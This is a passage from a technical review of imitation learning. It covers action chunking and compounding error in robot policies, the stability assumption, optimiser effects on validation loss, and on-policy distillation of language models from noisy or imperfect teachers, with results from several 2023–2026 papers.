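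Using the same furniture task, they then tried to reduce compounding error directly. If it were the main reason for chunking, more data or expert corrections should shift the best number of actions to execute at a time towards one. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, executing four actions at a time was best, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation predicts. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 made little further difference. Three rounds of 40 corrections shifted the best number slightly for the memoryless expert and not at all for the expert with hidden plans. This last result is weaker evidence against compounding error, because the corrections came from the same expert and so contained the same ambiguity.

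Giving the policy more frames removed much of the need for chunks. The table shows success rates on two tasks with a physical two-armed robot, each from 20 trials.

| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions executed | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip one pill out of a bottle | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Slide a paper slip into a small bag | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
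| | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With so few trials, the rises in the best score, from 75% to 90% and from 80% to 85%, could be due to chance. The change in the best number of actions, from eight to two on both tasks, is more convincing, especially because it also appeared in the simulations.

Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result seems to conflict with this, because their expert was deterministic and used only the visible state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that 100 demonstrations were too few, or that Zhang and colleagues kept only successful episodes, which may have made the expert's behaviour appear to depend on history. But discarding failures cannot change what a deterministic expert does in any given state, so the small dataset is more likely to explain the result. If so, compounding error may be a good reason for chunking when demonstrations are scarce, while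 memory may matter more when they are plentiful and come from people.

### How often the stability assumption holds

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, examined twelve simulated manipulation tasks, including tool hanging. At many states, Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how fast the original and altered trajectories separated or came together. The error was the size of a trained policy's typical prediction error. A state counted as stable if the deviation at least halved over the measuring period and unstable if it at least doubled, provided the direction of change was statistically clear.

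| Measuring period | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 0–6% | 67–96% | 3–31% |
| 8 steps | 0–6% | 14–54% | 40–85% |

The ranges cover the states in the demonstrations for the twelve tasks. The two rows differ because deviations tended to grow in the first few steps and then level off. Over 24 steps, this early growth was often too small to count as a doubling at the average rate.

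These results are compatible with the stability assumption, because the constant C allows for early growth and a system that shrinks deviations by 2% per step would count as unresolved. But such slow shrinkage weakens the guarantee. A chunk that has to reduce a deviation by a factor of three to offset the policy's reaction needs about 10 steps when ρ = 0.9 and about 54 when ρ = 0.98.

Tool hanging had the highest typical growth rate of the four tasks in its benchmark suite, and only 1.4% of its demonstrated states were stable. Yet chunking greatly improved success on this task in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Either chunking can limit errors under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, or much of the improvement had another cause.

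Letting the policy choose a new action at every step rarely made the system stable either. Almost no states had a deviation that grew under fixed actions but shrank under the policy's control. Goyal therefore recommends training policies on disturbed states, much as noise injection does.

### Validation loss and the choice of optimiser

Foster and colleagues' Walker2d clones had similar validation losses but very different rewards, so the training procedure may matter in ways that validation loss does not reveal. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block and colleagues, 2023) studied how errors grow when a trained policy acts on the results of its own actions. Simchowitz and colleagues cite it for the findings that the main difficulty is feedback between the system and an imperfect policy, rather than instability in the system itself, and that the choice of optimiser can affect the policy's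 performance in use.

Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, use linear systems to explain the mismatch. The validation loss weights the policy's error in each direction according to how much the expert's states vary in that direction, but when the policy is run, the weights depend on how much the learner's own states vary.

Consider a robot with two independent joints. Random disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 on the first joint and 0.01 on the second. After each step, the expert's control leaves 50% of any deviation in the first joint and 90% in the second. Clone P responds wrongly to the second joint and leaves 110% of its deviation. Clone Q makes an equally large mistake on the first joint and leaves 70%. Over 100 steps, their average squared errors are:

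| | Clone P | Clone Q |
|---|---|---|
| On the expert's states | 0.00002 | 0.053 |
| On the clone's own states | 208 | 0.078 |

Anyone choosing by validation loss would pick P by a wide margin, although its second joint goes out of control. The expert keeps that joint almost still, so P's mistake adds very little to the loss on the demonstrations.

The same imbalance affects training, because ordinary gradient descent mainly corrects errors in directions where the data vary a lot. DoPr rescales each layer's gradient according to the variation in that layer's inputs, so that the network also learns about directions with little variation. It then passes the result to a standard optimiser such as Adam. Zhang, Shah and colleagues report better performance in use on control, robotics and language tasks, without changing the data or the training objective. Validation loss did not consistently improve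 too, so comparing optimisers by validation loss alone could miss the benefit.

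## Noisy experts and on-policy distillation, 2023–2026

In a realizable problem, no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning for every policy class. Yet engineers often get a better student model by training it on its own text with feedback from a teacher model than by fine-tuning it on the teacher's text. Misspecification explains part of this, because the student is usually smaller than the teacher. But Sriraman and colleagues point out that the advantage also appears when both models have the same architecture and the teacher has only had further training by reinforcement learning, and they attribute this to mistakes the teacher makes.

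### Training a student on its own text

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treat distillation as imitation with an expert who answers queries, and borrow the main idea from DAgger. They begin with a student that can already write adequate answers, then repeat four steps:

1. With probability λ, draw a batch of prompts and let the student write the answers. Otherwise, take prompts and answers from a fixed dataset.
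2. At every position in each answer, have the teacher compute the probability of every possible next token.
3. Measure how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's at each position, and average the results.
4. Take a gradient step that reduces this average, treating the answers as fixed.

With λ = 1, the student trains only on its own text, much as in DAgger. But the teacher supplies a whole distribution rather than a single action as the label, and distillation uses each batch for one gradient step instead of adding it to a growing dataset.

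The loss is usually a KL divergence, which has two directions. Forward KL averages log(teacher's probability / student's probability) over the teacher's tokens. Reverse KL averages the inverse ratio's logarithm over the student's tokens. To see the difference, imagine a teacher that steers left or right round an obstacle and two students that cannot copy it exactly:

| | Left | Right | Straight on | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
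|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Undecided student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One-sided student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Minimising forward KL favours the undecided student, which hits the obstacle a third of the time, while minimising reverse KL favours the one-sided student, which is safe but has lost the teacher's variety. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. With a teacher of about three billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million, their on-policy method improved the students by 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did.

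Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses reverse KL, which the student can estimate from the tokens it generates. Each token's score is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. The lab reproduced a result from the Qwen3 developers, matching reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using this or closely related methods.

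Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, measured the benefit for models compressed to fewer than three bits per weight. They first trained each compressed student on fixed text, in most cases with the original model as the teacher. After this training, three Qwen3 models kept on average 86% of their original performance on questions that required no generated text, 56% on arithmetic problems with answers of about 130 tokens, and 27% on harder mathematics problems with answers of about 410 tokens. The problems with longer answers were also harder, so length may not be the only cause of the decline. But 70% of the smallest model's answers to the harder problems ended in repetitive loops, compared with 12% before compression.

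A further stage of training on the student's own text reduced the loops to 17% and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original 27.2%. Training for longer on fixed text helped much less. The gains may not be due to distillation alone, because the on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers.

### Copying an expert's mistakes

In Sriraman and colleagues' model, the expert follows its intended policy π^E with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. The learner therefore sees the policy

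π^η_h(a | s) = (1 − η) π^E_h(a | s) + η ν_h(a | s)

but its performance is measured against the clean expert, π^E.

Given enough demonstrations and a policy class that contains π^η, maximum likelihood finds π^η and reproduces its mistakes. For example, if the careful driver on the road with the ditch picks an action at random in 5% of steps, and half of these actions are wrong, the driver errs in 2.5% of steps. Over a horizon of 100, the clean policy earns 100 points, but the driver and a perfect clone both earn about 95.

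An easy repair is to make this clone always take the action to which it assigns the higher probability. It then holds in the centre, turns at the edge and earns all 100 points. The driver's mistakes even help, because they lead to the edge about twice per episode and so provide examples of recovery.

The repair works only for occasional mistakes. The weaver turns in the centre every time, so turning is also the clone's most likely action there. Correcting such an error requires information about rewards, as in AggreVaTe. It is also impossible to tell from demonstrations alone whether a driver who turns on 2.5% of visits to the centre does so by accident or on purpose. Sriraman and colleagues use a similar example to show that learning the clean policy requires some assumption about the noise.

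### Why demonstrations from a noisy expert may be uninformative

Random mistakes are more harmful if they prevent the expert from reaching the states that the learner needs to see. Suppose a road has 99 bends followed by a junction. At each bend, one action keeps the car on the road and any other puts it in the ditch for good. The learner knows how to take the bends but not whether the clean expert goes left or right at the junction. A noisy action is always wrong at a bend, and is left or right at random at the junction.

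With η = 0.05, a demonstration reaches the junction with probability 0.95^99, or 0.6%. There is a 54% chance that none of 100 demonstrations reaches it, in which case the learner takes the wrong turning half the time. The learner faces this choice in every episode because it drives the bends without noise.

Sriraman and colleagues use constructions of this kind to prove that every offline learner can need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with H, because an episode is free of noise with probability only (1 − η)^H.

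They also prove an upper bound, for a corrected form of cloning that knows η and ν. It fits the mixture (1 − η)π + ην to the demonstrations but then acts according to π alone. Let D²(π̂) again be the squared Hellinger distance, now from the clean expert, and D²_noisy the same distance after adding the noise to both policies. Then

D²(π̂) ≤ [ 2(1 + η(2κ − 1)) / (1 − η)^(H+2) ] · D²_noisy

The likelihood argument from the noise-free case still applies to D²_noisy, which is of order log(|Π|/δ)/n. Noise increases the number of demonstrations needed mainly through the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2). For η = 0.05 and H = 100, the learner may need about 187 times as many demonstrations, apart from constants. For the same η and H = 200, the factor is about 32,000. For η = 0.01 and H = 100 it is 2.8, so noise is a serious obstacle only when η is well above 1/H.

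The constant κ comes from a condition called domination. It requires that

ν_h(a | s) ≤ κ · ( π_h(a | s) + π^E_h(a | s) )

for every action that either policy ever takes. Deterministic policies always satisfy this with κ = 1. The condition fails if noise often produces an action that one of the policies takes only rarely. For example, suppose the clean expert never turns in some state, a rival policy turns there 1% of the time, and the noise turns half the time. Without noise, a single recorded turn rules out the rival's being wrong about turning. With η = 0.1, turns make up 5% of the records under the expert and 5.9% under the rival, which is a much harder difference to detect. D² for that one decision falls from 0.010 to 0.0004. Without domination, the corrected clone's error shrinks only like 1/√n, and the exponential factor remains.

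### Asking a noisy expert

An interactive learner can itself drive to the junction and ask which way to go. The noisy expert gives the right answer 97.5% of the time, so a majority vote over five episodes is wrong in about one case in 6,600. Noise still affects the expert's answers, but it no longer determines which states come next, so it does not accumulate over the episode.

To state this in general, let D²_query compare the noisy expert's answers with those of the learner after adding the same noise, both in states that the learner reaches. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, under domination, D²(π̂) is at most of order

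(1 + ηκ) / (1 − η)² · D²_query

For η = 0.05 and κ = 1, the multiplier is 1.16 at any horizon. Without domination, the bound becomes √(H · D²_query)/(1 − η), which still grows only polynomially.

Their algorithm NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) makes D²_query small when η and ν are known:

1. Give every policy in the class the same weight.
2. Run an episode, drawing each action from the weighted mixture of policies.
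3. Ask the noisy expert for an action in every visited state.
4. For each policy, add the noise and compute the probability of all the expert's answers. Multiply the policy's weight by this probability raised to the power 1/H, then rescale the weights.
5. After n rounds, return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

On average, D²(π̂) is then at most of order

H/(1 − η) · √( log|Π| / n )

For a fixed target error, the number of rounds grows like H², one factor of H more than the lower bound for interactive learners. Another of their algorithms removes the dependence on the horizon when domination holds, but its number of rounds grows in proportion to |Π| instead of log|Π|. They leave open whether a learner can avoid both the dependence on the horizon and the linear growth in |Π|.

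If the clean expert is deterministic, the learner needs only an upper limit α on η and a limit ρ on the probability that the noise gives to any one action, with α(1 + ρ) < 1, rather than η and ν themselves. This condition guarantees that the clean action is more common in the expert's answers than any particular wrong action. The algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, always plays the action whose supporting policies have the most total weight. It increases a policy's weight by a fixed factor each time the policy correctly predicts the expert's answer.

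The proof shows why the bound does not depend on the horizon. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, each disagreement with the clean expert reduces a policy's weight, relative to the expert's own policy, to at most 18% of its previous value on average. If NAILGUN makes at least one mistake in an episode, policies that disagreed with the clean expert somewhere in that episode must hold at least half the total weight. Such episodes therefore quickly shrink the wrong policies' weight relative to the expert's. For a class of a million policies, the expected number of episodes with a mistake is at most 34, regardless of how long the episodes are or how many the learner runs. The policy from a randomly chosen round out of n then has an expected loss of at most 34R/n.

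The table compares the number of demonstrations or rounds needed to reach D² = 0.1 with a deterministic expert, a million policies, η = 0.05 and constants set to one.

| Horizon | Corrected cloning | NAIL | NAILGUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27,000 | 15 million | 155 |
| 200 | 4.6 million | 61 million | 155 |
| 400 | 131 billion | 245 million | 155 |

NAIL's guarantee is better than corrected cloning's only for episodes longer than about 260 steps, but it also covers stochastic experts without domination. For a deterministic expert, NAILGUN has a large advantage even in short episodes.

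### Addition and word problems

For neural networks, Sriraman and colleagues replace the weights with gradient descent. The student generates answers greedily, choosing its most likely token at each step, and the loss compares its full next-token distribution with the teacher's at every position. NAIL-F uses forward KL and NAIL-R uses reverse KL. In standard on-policy distillation, the student samples its tokens instead. The experiments omit the step that adds noise to the student's probabilities.

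In the first task, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote down each running total. The clean teacher was almost perfect. The noisy teacher had a 0.2 probability of replacing each digit with a random one, and after its first mistake it wrote only random digits. Only 0.3% of the noisy teacher's answers were free of errors.

With the clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts. With the noisy teacher, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and both versions of standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from three million examples.

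The design of the noise makes this result more extreme than it might otherwise be. The teacher also gives random feedback after any mistake by the student, so the feedback soon becomes useless when the student samples its tokens. For the same reason, sampled training with forward KL stayed near chance even at η = 0. A little randomness in the student's text did no harm, but at a sampling temperature of 0.5 both versions of NAIL did much worse with the noisy teacher. The cloning baseline used plain maximum likelihood, so the experiment does not test the corrected clone.

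The second task used GSM-8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The teacher and student were Gemma 3 models with one billion and 270 million parameters, respectively. The teacher solved 60% of the problems at a sampling temperature of 1, the clean setting, and none at temperature 4. The student initially solved 9%.

With the clean teacher, every on-policy method clearly beat cloning, and the two that used forward KL reached about 40%. The student is much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification is a likely reason. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation ended at 0%, while NAIL-R still improved on the original student. The results for NAIL-F are unclear because the paper's main text reports that only NAIL-R worked, but its appendix reports that both did.

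Raising the teacher's temperature makes its output less accurate but preserves the ranking of its tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and at temperature 1 the teacher gives the right one a probability of 99% and splits the rest equally among the others. At temperature 4, the right token's probability falls to 0.06%, so the teacher produces nonsense. But that token is still 56 times as likely as any other, and a student can learn to prefer it. This explains how a student can outperform a teacher that solves nothing. The problem is artificial, since anyone who controls the teacher could lower its temperature.

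These experiments show that noise can make on-policy training much better than cloning, but they don't show that noise causes the advantage in ordinary use. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* found that fine-tuning was enough when the student could represent the teacher, which suggests that misspecification often matters more than noise.

### Distributional DAgger

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) studies a teacher that is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution or the error log from a failed program. Its method, DistIL, trains the student to predict the teacher's tokens at positions in the student's own text. This loss equals the forward KL up to a term that does not depend on the student, and requires only samples from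 the teacher. DistIL also makes an early token less likely if it leads to later disagreement with the teacher. Most on-policy distillation ignores this effect because it treats the student's text as fixed.

They prove that reverse KL can temporarily reduce the reward even when the teacher is better than the student. The next table gives an example with three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Each update is one tenth of a full step towards the teacher.

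| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.600 | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0.60 |
| Student | 0.050 | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0.33 |
| Student after a reverse-KL step | 0.085 | 0.387 | 0.529 | 0.28 |
| Student after a DistIL step | 0.105 | 0.495 | 0.400 | 0.35 |

The reverse-KL step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by a power of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, then rescales the results to sum to one. The mediocre answer loses so much probability that rescaling raises the bad answer's probability. DistIL's step moves each probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's value, so the reward rises. In this example, further reverse-KL steps would eventually match the teacher's probabilities, so the problem matters mainly if training stops early or the teacher keeps changing.

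After n rounds, DistIL's reward falls short of the teacher's by at most order

σ · √(HC) · (C_0/n)^(1/4) + μHC · √(C_0/n)

Here σ² measures the effect of the teacher's random choices on its reward, μ is the recovery cost, and C and C_0 measure how poorly the student's behaviour covers the teacher's. For a deterministic teacher, σ = 0, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Halving NAILGUN's bound takes only twice as many.

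The two guarantees also use different benchmarks for the student. Agrawal and colleagues compare it with the teacher as it is, so a student that copies all the teacher's mistakes satisfies their bound. Sriraman and colleagues compare it with the clean expert, but must make assumptions about the noise.

On science questions, DistIL raised the average accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 76.1% in five hours of training. A reverse-KL method called SDPO reached 73.0%, and the better of two reinforcement learning runs reached 71.1%. DistIL differs from SDPO in its loss and in how it treats early tokens, so this comparison does not show which change helped.

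### Where on-policy distillation fails

Querying the teacher on the student's text helps only if the teacher gives useful answers there. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. It reports that training on the first 30% of the tokens in each answer worked about as well as training on all of them, while the student learned almost nothing from training on the last 30%. The teacher's accuracy fell almost to the student's level when it had to continue a long passage of the student's text.

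Even the expert often cannot rescue a bad start, so the recovery cost in DAgger's analysis is high. Sriraman and colleagues' model does not allow for this, since it gives the expert the same error rate η in every state. A remedy in the position-bias study gives later tokens less weight as the student's text becomes less typical of the teacher. With a larger student and teacher, this mainly sped up learning, raising accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten training steps, but only from 48.0% to 49.7% by the end.

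A student must also start out good enough to produce text worth correcting. Chen and colleagues' compressed models solved almost nothing before the first stage of training on fixed text, so on-policy distillation could not have been that first stage. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the teacher's way of reasoning must be compatible with the student's and that the teacher must have abilities the student did not encounter in its own training, so a higher-scoring teacher is not always enough.

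Better use of recorded text can sometimes replace on-policy training. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained students on a mixture of hard labels (single tokens sampled from the teacher) and soft labels (the teacher's full distributions over the next token). Adding hard labels made the students match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but it reduced the additional error on their own text by a larger amount.

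They explain this by dividing positions into "bridges", where a wrong token ruins what follows, and "gardens", where many tokens are acceptable. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on a few tokens, which is safer at bridges, while soft labels preserve variety in gardens. With forward KL and unlimited data, both kinds of label have the same best solution, so the benefit must come from limited data, limited capacity or the way training proceeds. Across seven pairs of models, the mixed methods outperformed the on-policy baselines and reduced the resources needed for training by a factor of 9.7.
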